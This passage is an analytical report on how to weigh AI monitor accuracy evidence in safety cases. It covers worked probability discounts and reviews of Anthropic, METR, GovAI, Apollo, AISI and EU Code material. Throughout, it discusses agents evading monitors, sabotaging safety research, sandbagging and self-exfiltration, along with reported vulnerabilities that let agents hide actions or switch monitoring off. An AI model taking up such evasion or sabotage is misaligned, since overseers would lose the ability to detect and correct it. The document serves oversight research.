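The objections to numbers apply mainly to expert judgements, such as the 10% doubt about relevance. The 1% bound from the 300 transcripts is ordinary statistics, at least for the validation distribution. A developer that states a reduced figure should therefore report the bound and the doubt separately, and state how large the doubt could be before the conclusion fails.

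### Supporting evidence only

A developer that can't defend any figure for the discount could report the test result but base the safety claim on something else, such as evidence that the model can't do serious harm. This avoids inventing a number and still gives reviewers a result they would want to know, since failing the test would certainly have been a cause for concern.

But "supporting" has no fixed meaning, and readers may give the result more weight than the developer intended. Hawkins and colleagues complain about material that authors include "just in case", without explaining its relevance. The developer can check for reliance on the monitor by deleting it from the safety case and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. If the conclusion doesn't follow, the case was relying on the monitor, and the developer needs one of the other policies. If it does, the test result is reassuring,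 but the developer can't use it to justify giving agents more access.

### A case that holds if the monitor fails

The remaining policy is to set the monitor's recall to zero and redesign the system until the risk is acceptable at that recall. For example, a company could stop its agents from changing important systems without a person's approval. Hawkins and colleagues give the hardware equivalent, which is to add a backup when nobody can show with enough confidence that the software is safe. Setting recall to zero is the only one of the four policies that covers both an evasive agent and a shift nobody has thought of.

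Barrett and colleagues reach a similar view by considering monitoring after release. Developers often answer doubts about novel attacks by promising to monitor for them once the system is released. But nobody can be confident of detecting something whose nature is unknown, so the promise raises the same doubt. They suggest putting more weight on resilience. Feakins and colleagues make the related point that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not just because they don't crash in tests.

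Relying on other safeguards makes agents less useful. Those safeguards also need their own evidence, which may be no better than the monitor's. In Anthropic's incidents, for example, a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. People who approve hundreds of actions a day will also miss some harmful ones.

A developer can combine policies within one safety case. Range limits suit the differences between validation data and deployment that the developer can measure, and a reduced accuracy figure suits the doubt that remains. For evasive agents, it is usually better not to rely on the monitor at all.

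### A worked argument for the 300 transcripts

This example uses the earlier version of the test, in which the monitor missed none of the 30 transcripts of each of ten kinds. The safety case needs monitoring to stop at least half of the dangerous actions by the company's coding agents. The relevant part of the case could read as follows.

- **Top claim:** In the approved range, monitoring has at least a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous action by an agent that isn't trying to evade it.
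- **Approved range:** The range covers one agent model with its current tools, on software tasks, up to the longest transcript tested. Any other session waits for a person's approval.
- **Evidence:** The monitor flagged 300 out of 300 dangerous transcripts. Separate tests support 95% coverage and 80% follow-up.
- **Legitimacy argument:** The team planted dangerous actions in copies of real sessions from the approved range, covering every kind of harm on the company's list of threats. The monitor flagged almost none of the unaltered sessions, so it was reacting to the planted actions. It should react in the same way to real actions of these kinds.
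- **Defeater 1:** Real dangerous actions may belong to untested kinds. *Answer:* People who had not seen the ten kinds wrote 60 dangerous scenarios, and all 60 fitted one of them. The case assumes that up to 5% of real actions don't fit, and counts all of those as missed.
- **Defeater 2:** Planted actions may be easier to spot than real ones. *Answer:* The team can't refute this. The case allows a 10% chance that the monitor catches no real dangerous actions.
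- **Defeater 3:** An agent that knows the monitor's weaknesses could act only where it would be missed. *Answer:* The case claims no credit against such an agent. It relies on permissions instead, so no agent can change live systems or safety experiments without a person's approval.

For any mix of the ten kinds, the upper bound on the miss rate is 9.5%. Adding the untested 5% gives 0.95 × 9.5% + 5%, or 14.0%. The assessor's total doubt about this figure is 20%, made up of 10% for relevance and 5% for each of the two statistical bounds. (This treats a 95% confidence level as a 95% belief, which is a simplification.) Counting the monitor as useless if any of these doubts is right, the discounted figures are:

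P(miss) ≤ 0.20 + 0.80 × 14.0% ≈ 31%

P(stopped) ≥ 0.95 × 69% × 0.80 ≈ 52%

The claim narrowly passes. Using the original 1% would have given 75%. Defeater 2 would have left a plain claim of "at most 1% missed" unsupported, but the weaker claim is still supported because it already allows for the doubt.

The claim fails once the doubt about relevance exceeds about 13%. Nobody can reliably tell a 10% doubt from a 14% one, so a reviewer could fairly reject the argument as it stands. If the team tested 300 transcripts of each kind without a miss, the claim would hold up to a doubt of about 20%. The 60 scenarios are also weaker evidence than they look, because the people who wrote them may share the team's blind spots. Real dangerous actions would be a much better check on both defeaters.

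The safety case should also state what voids the claim. Anything that makes the test evidence expire would void it, such as a change of monitor or agent model, or twelve weeks without a fresh test. It would also be void if an incident or a red team revealed a kind of action that the monitor consistently misses, if measured coverage fell below 95%, or if follow-up fell below 80%.

When any of these happens, a person must approve every session until the developer has repaired the argument. Some changes may be hard to detect. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications run on another company's model, which can change without warning. A developer in that position needs a fixed version of the model or a contract that requires notice before each update. Someone must also be responsible for the list and have the authority to suspend the agents. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety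 cases for advanced AI concentrate on the decision to deploy and give too little attention to the rest of the system's life.

### A second monitor tested on the same data

Suppose the developer adds a second monitor, which also flags all 300 transcripts. Even on the validation distribution, the upper bound on how often both monitors miss the same dangerous case is still 1%, because the test still has 0 such misses in 300 transcripts. Multiplying the two monitors' 1% bounds to get 0.01% is valid only if they miss cases independently, and a test in which neither missed anything can't show whether they do. Showing 0.01% directly would take about 30,000 dangerous transcripts, none of them missed by both monitors.

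Most of the doubt about whether the transcripts resemble real attacks also applies to both monitors together. Suppose this doubt is 10% for each monitor, and eight of those ten percentage points come from a common cause. The chance that both test results are irrelevant is then about 8%, so adding the second monitor removes only a fifth of the doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby give rules for combining two lines of evidence. Suppose testing makes an assessor 95% sure that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code makes the assessor 90% sure. If the two are independent, the doubts multiply (5% × 10% = 0.5%) and confidence rises to 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by the assessor's confidence that the two are independent and diverse enough. If that is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This seems too harsh, since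 losing independence wouldn't make the testing worthless. For lines of evidence that may overlap, they also give a more cautious rule, which counts only the stronger line and so gives 95%.

That is a sensible default for two monitors tested on the same transcripts. To claim more, the developer has to show that the monitors have different weaknesses. Hawkins and colleagues similarly recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share an assurance deficit.

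The developer can measure the overlap by deliberately weakening both monitors, for example by raising each one's threshold until it misses 30 of the 300 transcripts. If the misses were independent, about three transcripts would get past both. If 20 do, the second monitor catches only a third of the transcripts the first one misses, although it catches 90% of all the transcripts. The overlap may be different at the normal thresholds, and it may be larger on real attacks.

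A second monitor deserves more credit if a different team builds its test cases, or if it reads something other than the transcript, such as network logs. But it also adds false alarms, and if these overload the reviewers, follow-up can fall by enough to cancel a small gain in recall.

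## How AI companies, reviewers and regulators treat monitor evidence

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is one of the few public documents that argue step by step from monitor evidence to a conclusion about safety. It covers the period up to 15 July and focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. One of its threat models is "misalignment in high-stakes settings", where a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. The standard example is altering the results of safety research. Anthropic rates this risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

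### Where monitors enter Anthropic's argument

Anthropic splits the expected harm into three factors. Roughly, they are the chance that a kind of misalignment exists, the harm it would cause if nobody intervened, and the chance that safeguards fail to prevent that harm. Monitoring bears most obviously on the last factor, and Anthropic gives a separate verdict on it for each of several cases:

| Source of catastrophic harm | Anthropic's verdict on mitigation |
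|---|---|
| Reversible threats from internal use | likely |
| Diffuse sandbagging (quietly holding back effort across many tasks) | likely |
| Irreversible threats from internal use | likely |
| Use by outside customers | somewhat likely |
| Unknown misalignment that affects the model's behaviour almost everywhere | somewhat likely |

The first four rows cover misalignment that Anthropic already knows about or that appears only in some situations. Anthropic uses weaker wording when it discusses customers' use, but it also considers harm from that use less likely to begin with. For unknown, pervasive misalignment, it relies mainly on the argument that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

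That argument depends on detection too. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company uses to evaluate and restrain them. Several later claims build on this one. If a model couldn't hide serious misbehaviour, and nobody has seen any, the model probably isn't seriously misaligned.

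A doubt about detection therefore counts twice, because it weakens both the evidence that misalignment is absent and the safeguard against misalignment that is present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 10% chance of severe hidden misalignment before anyone looked. Oversight would notice it with probability *D*, and nobody has noticed anything. Bayes' rule puts the remaining chance of misalignment at

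0.1(1 − *D*) / (0.1(1 − *D*) + 0.9).

If *D* is also the chance that oversight would stop the harm later, the results are:

| *D* | Chance that the model is misaligned | Chance that it is misaligned and oversight fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 6.5% |

Lowering *D* from 90% to 50% makes oversight five times as likely to fail but the final figure 24 times as high. *D* need not have the same value in both uses, since noticing misalignment in a test differs from catching it in use. But the two values probably rise and fall together, so an assessor who discounts *D* only for the safeguard will discount too little.

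### Four steps from a harmful act to a mitigated one

The monitor does most of its work in the claim about reversible threats from internal use. Anthropic argues for it in four steps:

1. A model that took harmful actions would probably take them more than once.
2. Many of those actions would probably fall where monitoring applies.
3. Anthropic would then probably detect at least one.
4. Having detected one, Anthropic would probably mitigate the harm.

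Chaining claims qualified by words like "probably" is risky because the doubts accumulate. If an argument has four steps, and each has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is only 41%. For the conclusion to have an 80% chance, each step needs nearly 95%.

Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, gives the first step some support. A model with that tendency would repeat the behaviour if the situation came up again. But some situations may come up only once, and a model trying to avoid detection has reason to make only a few attempts. The step therefore suits accidents much better than it suits an evasive model.

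The second step depends on how sure a company can be about where its monitors run. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, published by The Next Web, reports that classifiers meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and disclosing it led the company to revise a past risk rating for the worse. These classifiers were filters against misuse, not the monitors that read agents' transcripts. Still, no accuracy test would have revealed the gap, because the classifiers could have had perfect recall on everything they ran on.

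Anthropic's evidence for the third step includes tests on synthetic attacks. The step requires only one detection, so it can tolerate even a fairly high miss rate per transcript, as long as the misses don't share a cause. The earlier calculation with ten attempts shows how much this condition matters. The retest on real incidents was less encouraging, with the offline pipeline flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions.

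A monitor that flags only 1% of harmful actions can still look adequate. If an agent takes 300 harmful actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is 95%. But the expected number is only three, among roughly 100,000 other flags that week. If later filters pass one in ten genuine flags to a person, each action has a 0.1% chance of reaching a reviewer, and the chance that any of the 300 does falls to 26%. A claim that monitoring would "detect at least one" action should therefore mean that a person would recognise it.

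Anthropic restricts the argument to reversible threats because of the fourth step. A late detection is still useful if staff can undo the damage. For irreversible threats, Anthropic argues separately that the likely routes to harm are a model copying itself out of the company or setting up a lasting unauthorised deployment inside it, and that safeguards would probably stop either in time. Offline monitoring is less useful against these threats because a single undetected success may be enough to cause the harm. The report's monitoring appendix also covers measures that can block an action before it takes effect, such as sandboxes (isolated environments for running agents), reviews of proposed code changes and blocking classifiers.

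### Stated limits and the change of rating

Anthropic lists three main limitations besides the possibility of stronger covert capabilities. Relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Models may recognise that they are being tested more often than the company believes. Some forms of situation-dependent misalignment may also be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

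The first of these affects how long any monitor test stays relevant. The other two mostly affect evidence about the monitored model. They also affect the monitor if the company bases its synthetic attacks on behaviour seen in tests, because the monitor will then have little exposure to behaviour that appears only outside tests.

Anthropic also acknowledges gaps in its evidence. It is less confident than before that severe misalignment would be easy to spot, partly because of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of another incident, which occurred while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5.

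SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the new rating to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Incidents like these should move an assessor's rating in this direction, but it is harder to judge whether the rating moved by the right amount.

Part of the increase could come from a change in how Anthropic defines the threat. In February, Anthropic called it "sabotage" and counted actions that raise the risk of future catastrophic outcomes. The August definition is broader and counts actions that raise the risk of "significantly harmful" outcomes.

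Anthropic also uses the labels loosely. The February summary described all the priority risks as "low", although the rating for sabotage was "very low but not negligible". In June, before the August report raised the formal rating, the document accompanying the release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 said that alignment risk remained low. Readers can't use the labels "very low" and "low" to work out how much less credit the monitors were given.

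In its February report, Anthropic took a different approach to the difference between testing and deployment. In an appendix, it cited the continuity between Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models to address both the risk from distribution shift and its trust in its automated monitoring tools. The reasoning is that tools that worked on earlier models should work on a new model that resembles them. This is reasonable while models change slowly, but by August Anthropic had developed two successors to Mythos 5, which it had released only in June, and was naming sudden changes with scale as a limitation.

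### METR's agreement for a different reason

In October, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and their risks, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

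METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

That last doubt reduces how much anyone can learn from the rating. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, and that Anthropic would report "low" 90% of the time when that was true. If it would also report "low" 10% of the time when the risk was higher, the report should raise the reader's confidence to 97%. If it would do so 60% of the time, the confidence rises only to 86%. (The percentages are invented, since METR gave none.)

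METR also said that examples Anthropic had left out of the public report led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples are still private, so readers can't tell how much weaker. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary written before METR's review, thezvi called the August report's disclosures a moderately positive sign, presuming that the company wasn't silently omitting the worst of it. METR's comment means that the published examples are not a fair sample, but it doesn't show that Anthropic omitted the worst, and a company can have security reasons for withholding details of its monitoring.

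In safety-case terms, METR treated the monitor only as supporting evidence. Its conclusion rests on what the models can't yet do, so it would hold without the monitoring results. But it could soon become outdated. Once models can do serious harm, the same monitoring evidence would have to support the case by itself, and METR has already judged that evidence to be weak.

A lightweight review can't determine how weak the monitor evidence is. METR's reviewers didn't have the deeper access that Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. That kind of access has already proved useful, since Anthropic found its fourth real incident in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

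### How much of OpenAI's traffic a monitor could see

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of rogue AI deployments. In October, METR published a second pilot, in which researchers had deep access to OpenAI's internal systems and tested the monitoring there directly.

METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as powerful qualified for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The estimate is unusually useful because companies rarely let outsiders estimate coverage. With the 99% recall and 80% follow-up assumed earlier, monitoring would stop 59% of dangerous actions at the low end of the range and 74% at the high end.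 Lowering recall from 99% to 90% at the high end would reduce the share stopped by about seven percentage points, roughly half the 15-point gap caused by uncertainty about coverage. A company in this position would learn more from finding out what share of its traffic is monitored than from running another 300 synthetic attacks.

These percentages apply to dangerous actions only if those actions are spread across traffic in the same way as harmless ones. METR found reasons to doubt this for an agent trying to evade monitoring. One vulnerability could have let agents hide hundreds of their recent actions from monitoring, and two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. In principle, OpenAI's coding agents could also have bypassed safety restrictions and taken any action available to the person running them. If an agent knew about these weaknesses, monitoring might have covered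 almost none of its harmful actions, regardless of the average coverage.

OpenAI has since said that it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, and METR has not evaluated that statement. The 75% to 94% estimate is about traffic eligible for monitoring before the researchers reported their results, and nobody outside the company can yet say how much the fixes changed it.

### What the companies publish about accuracy

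GovAI reviewed what AI companies disclose about the offline monitors that read their internal agents' transcripts. As far as it knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about them, and it concluded that outsiders can't assess the overall effectiveness of either company's monitoring from public information.

GovAI says Anthropic's reporting leaves out what happens to synthetic attacks after the monitor flags them. OpenAI compares its monitor's flags with those raised by employees. Using a second way to detect problems is a sound idea, but employees and the monitor may notice the same obvious cases.

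Google DeepMind has published some of the most informative accuracy figures of any company. Its study of probes for cyberattack requests, discussed earlier, reported separate miss rates for inputs that its researchers had left out of training or validation. But those probes screen requests from users, so the study doesn't measure how often a monitor would catch one of Google DeepMind's own agents sabotaging its work.

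GovAI makes five recommendations, each of which would supply a different part of the argument from a flag to a stopped action:

| GovAI's recommendation | What it would let an outsider estimate |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs that the company monitors, for each type of deployment | Coverage |
| Report the share of synthetic attack transcripts that the pipeline sends to human review | Recall after all the automated filters |
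| Report the share of those transcripts that reviewers escalate | Whether people recognise what they are shown |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Whether a response could come soon enough |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to hypothetical real ones | Whether the second and third figures apply to real attacks |

The extra figures could substantially change a reader's view. Suppose a company's monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks, later filters keep 60% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what reaches them. Only 43% of the attacks end in an escalation. If the monitor covers 85% of dangerous actions, the share falls to 37%, without accounting for whether the escalation came in time. If the company published only the 90%, the figure would be true, but readers would learn very little about how well the whole monitoring process works.

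The fifth and last recommendation is the hardest to satisfy. GovAI notes that the figures for review and escalation are informative only if synthetic attacks resemble real ones, but a company can't measure this resemblance from its logs. A company could follow the other four recommendations exactly and still report excellent results on attacks that are too easy to catch. To make the fifth checkable, it could publish miss rates for each kind of attack, including kinds it left out while building the monitor, and say who wrote the attacks and what they knew.

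Counts of known incidents need the same sort of detail. US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic after it disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. A follow-up letter from Casar's office asked which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered. Without those details, readers can't apply the rate to any other set of runs. The letter also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no other incidents, and there turned out to be a fourth.

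### Claims for evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming, has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific safety claims. In November, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, applied this approach to monitoring. They propose six claims for evaluators to check, beginning with these three:

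- **Coverage:** Monitors run in every setting where the company uses its models internally.
- **Capability:** If a rogue internal deployment occurred, meaning an AI system operating inside the company outside its control, monitors would detect it.
- **Trust:** The company can trust the monitors themselves.

They leave out measures for containing damage, such as sandboxes, and focus on whether people would notice an agent subverting a monitor and properly disclose the incident.

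The coverage claim sets a much higher standard than companies currently meet. OpenAI's monitoring would have failed it in METR's pilot, where at least 6% of the relevant traffic was not eligible for monitoring. An average can hide this kind of gap, but an evaluator can check a claim about every setting by looking for exceptions.

The capability claim is harder to test because it concerns an event the company hopes will never happen. Even after a perfect score on synthetic deployments, the evaluator would still have to argue that a real deployment would be similar. An evaluator inside the company who can read real transcripts and see how agents get permissions should be able to build more realistic cases than an outsider can. But this access doesn't help with forms of misbehaviour that nobody inside the company has thought of.

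The trust claim covers a problem that accuracy tests can miss. Monitors are often built from the developer's internal models, so a monitor may share the monitored model's faults. If a monitor deliberately let a similar model's sabotage through, it could still flag every synthetic attack it recognised as a test. Testing with more synthetic attacks would not expose this, so the evaluator would need separate evidence about the monitor's behaviour.

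An earlier proposal, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), sets out a broader set of four claims that developers should be able to make. Two are that a model never attempted subversion during internal deployment, and that monitoring would detect subversive reasoning. The first depends heavily on the second. Suppose oversight has an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, and it has caught none. Four attempts would all go unnoticed 6% of the time and five would 3% of the time, so the clean record rules out five or more attempts at 95% confidence, but not one to four. Even with a 90% chance of detection per attempt, a single attempt would be missed one time in ten. A clean record can therefore support a claim that there were few attempts, but a claim that there were none needs a far better detector or other evidence.

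Apollo announced a pilot with OpenAI in the same month. A team of six will work inside the company for four months and study training, evaluations and internal deployment, including whether anyone could detect reasoning relevant to subversion. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. This should make the results easier to weigh than those of a review whose readers don't know what the reviewers could see. The pilot has just begun, so it offers no evidence yet about how accurate OpenAI's monitors are.

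### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

Most of this evidence comes from tests on particular models, and successors may be harder to monitor. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-deployment tests. AISI defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. Monitors typically read an agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. If a model plans without writing its plans down, or writes them in a way that a monitor can't follow, the monitor gets less usable information even though the monitor itself hasn't changed.

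Recall depends on both the monitor and the model it monitors, so a figure that is accurate for one model may be wrong for a later one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be an example. It performs better than its predecessors but is also better at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

This weakens the usual argument for applying old evidence to a new model, which is that the new situation is probably no worse than the old one. If the old miss rate was 1%, cutting an assessor's confidence in that argument from 90% to 50% would raise the worst-case chance of a miss from 10.9% to 50.5%. The second figure is very pessimistic because it assumes that a model that is harder to monitor would evade the monitor every time, but the assessor needs some evidence from the new model to lower it.

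AISI's findings are about the conditions that make monitoring possible, and they don't include a rate at which accuracy decays. When those conditions weaken, a particular monitor could lose a lot of recall or none. Frequent retests still matter because small losses can compound. If each new model raised the miss rate by half, for example, a rate of 1% would be 2.3% after two models and 7.6% after five. No single increase would look alarming, so a developer that retested only after an incident could easily find that its published figure was several models out of date.

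The trend could also go the other way for a while, since developers can train monitors on newer models' transcripts or give them more to read. In AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis to assess how people's ability to audit models, monitor them and investigate incidents is likely to change. All three matter for a safety case. If investigations get harder, the company also loses one of its few ways to find out what its monitor missed.

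### The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice

European regulators have come closest to requiring a discount. Companies can voluntarily sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts wrote for the European Commission, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk and to include a safety margin when deciding whether a model meets them.

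The margin has to suit the risk in question and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three things:

- **The sources of risk.** A model's capabilities may improve after the assessment, for example.
- **The assessment itself.** Testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do. The Code also mentions how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
- **The mitigations.** Somebody may circumvent, deactivate or subvert them.

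All three apply to monitors. A more capable successor can make old results irrelevant, the test set may be too easy, and METR, in its work at OpenAI, found settings that could deactivate monitoring. The reference to past accuracy is especially helpful because it supports the earlier suggestion to base doubt about a test on a track record.

Signatories also have to describe the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must justify accepting the risk and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions resemble the list of events that should void a safety case. If a change makes the evaluations less applicable outside the test setting, signatories should update the report.

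The Code leaves the size of the margin to the company. It sets no minimum and no rule for whether to express the margin as a multiple of the measured risk, a confidence level or a judgement in words. The same margin can be generous or inadequate, depending on the problem it is meant to cover. Suppose a company needs a miss rate below 5% and has measured an upper bound of 1%, which it describes as a fivefold margin. That is just enough if no kind of attack becomes more than five times as common. It is also enough if there is about a 4% chance that the test is irrelevant and the monitor misses every attack. If that chance is 10%, the upper bound rises to 10.9%, which is above the company's limit.

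The Code also doesn't settle how a margin should deal with an evasive model. A multiple of an average miss rate means little if the model can choose the cases that the monitor misses. The Code mentions subversion, so its drafters had considered this possibility, but a company could respond by increasing the margin when it ought to stop relying on the monitor. The AI Office receives companies' full reports and can question that choice. Outsiders may not be able to, because companies need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

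### Explicit, implicit and missing discounts

Current practice contains more discounts than the published accuracy figures suggest, but hardly any of them have a stated size.

| Reason to discount | Who allows for it, and how |
|---|---|
| **Explicit** | |
| Assessments and mitigations may be worse than they look | The EU Code requires a margin of unstated size |
| Mitigation is less certain for customers' use and for pervasive misalignment | Anthropic weakens "likely" to "somewhat likely" |
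| Real incidents have occurred | Anthropic raised its risk rating |
| Monitoring and alignment evidence is weak | METR relies mainly on limited capabilities |
| **Implicit** | |
| The monitor may miss any single harmful action | Anthropic expects repeated actions to give it further chances |
| The new model may differ from earlier ones | Anthropic argued in February from continuity between models |
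| **Missing from the public evidence** | |
| Synthetic attacks may be easier to catch than real ones | GovAI asks companies to make them similar, but there is no agreed measure |
| Later filters may discard correct flags | GovAI asks for the share that reaches human review |
| Every attempt may share one blind spot | The four-step argument has no separate allowance for it |
| The result may be out of date | AISI reports a trend, without a rate for any one monitor |

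The implicit discounts are the easiest to overlook because they look like arguments in the monitor's favour. In its point about repeated actions, Anthropic concedes that the monitor will miss some of them, but assumes the misses are independent enough for the monitor to catch another attempt. In its argument from continuity, it assumes the difference between old and new models is too small to need quantifying. Both assumptions could be reasonable for a particular model, but a reviewer has to find them before asking for evidence.

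A company could supply two of the missing items, the share of flags that survive the pipeline and an up-to-date result, by sending fresh synthetic attacks through its entire pipeline whenever it changed a model and publishing how many reached a reviewer. It already has the attacks and the pipeline, so GovAI's recommendation would require little more than reviewers' time. The gap between synthetic and real attacks, and the blind spot that every attempt might share, are much harder to measure because the evidence would have to come from misbehaviour the monitor missed.
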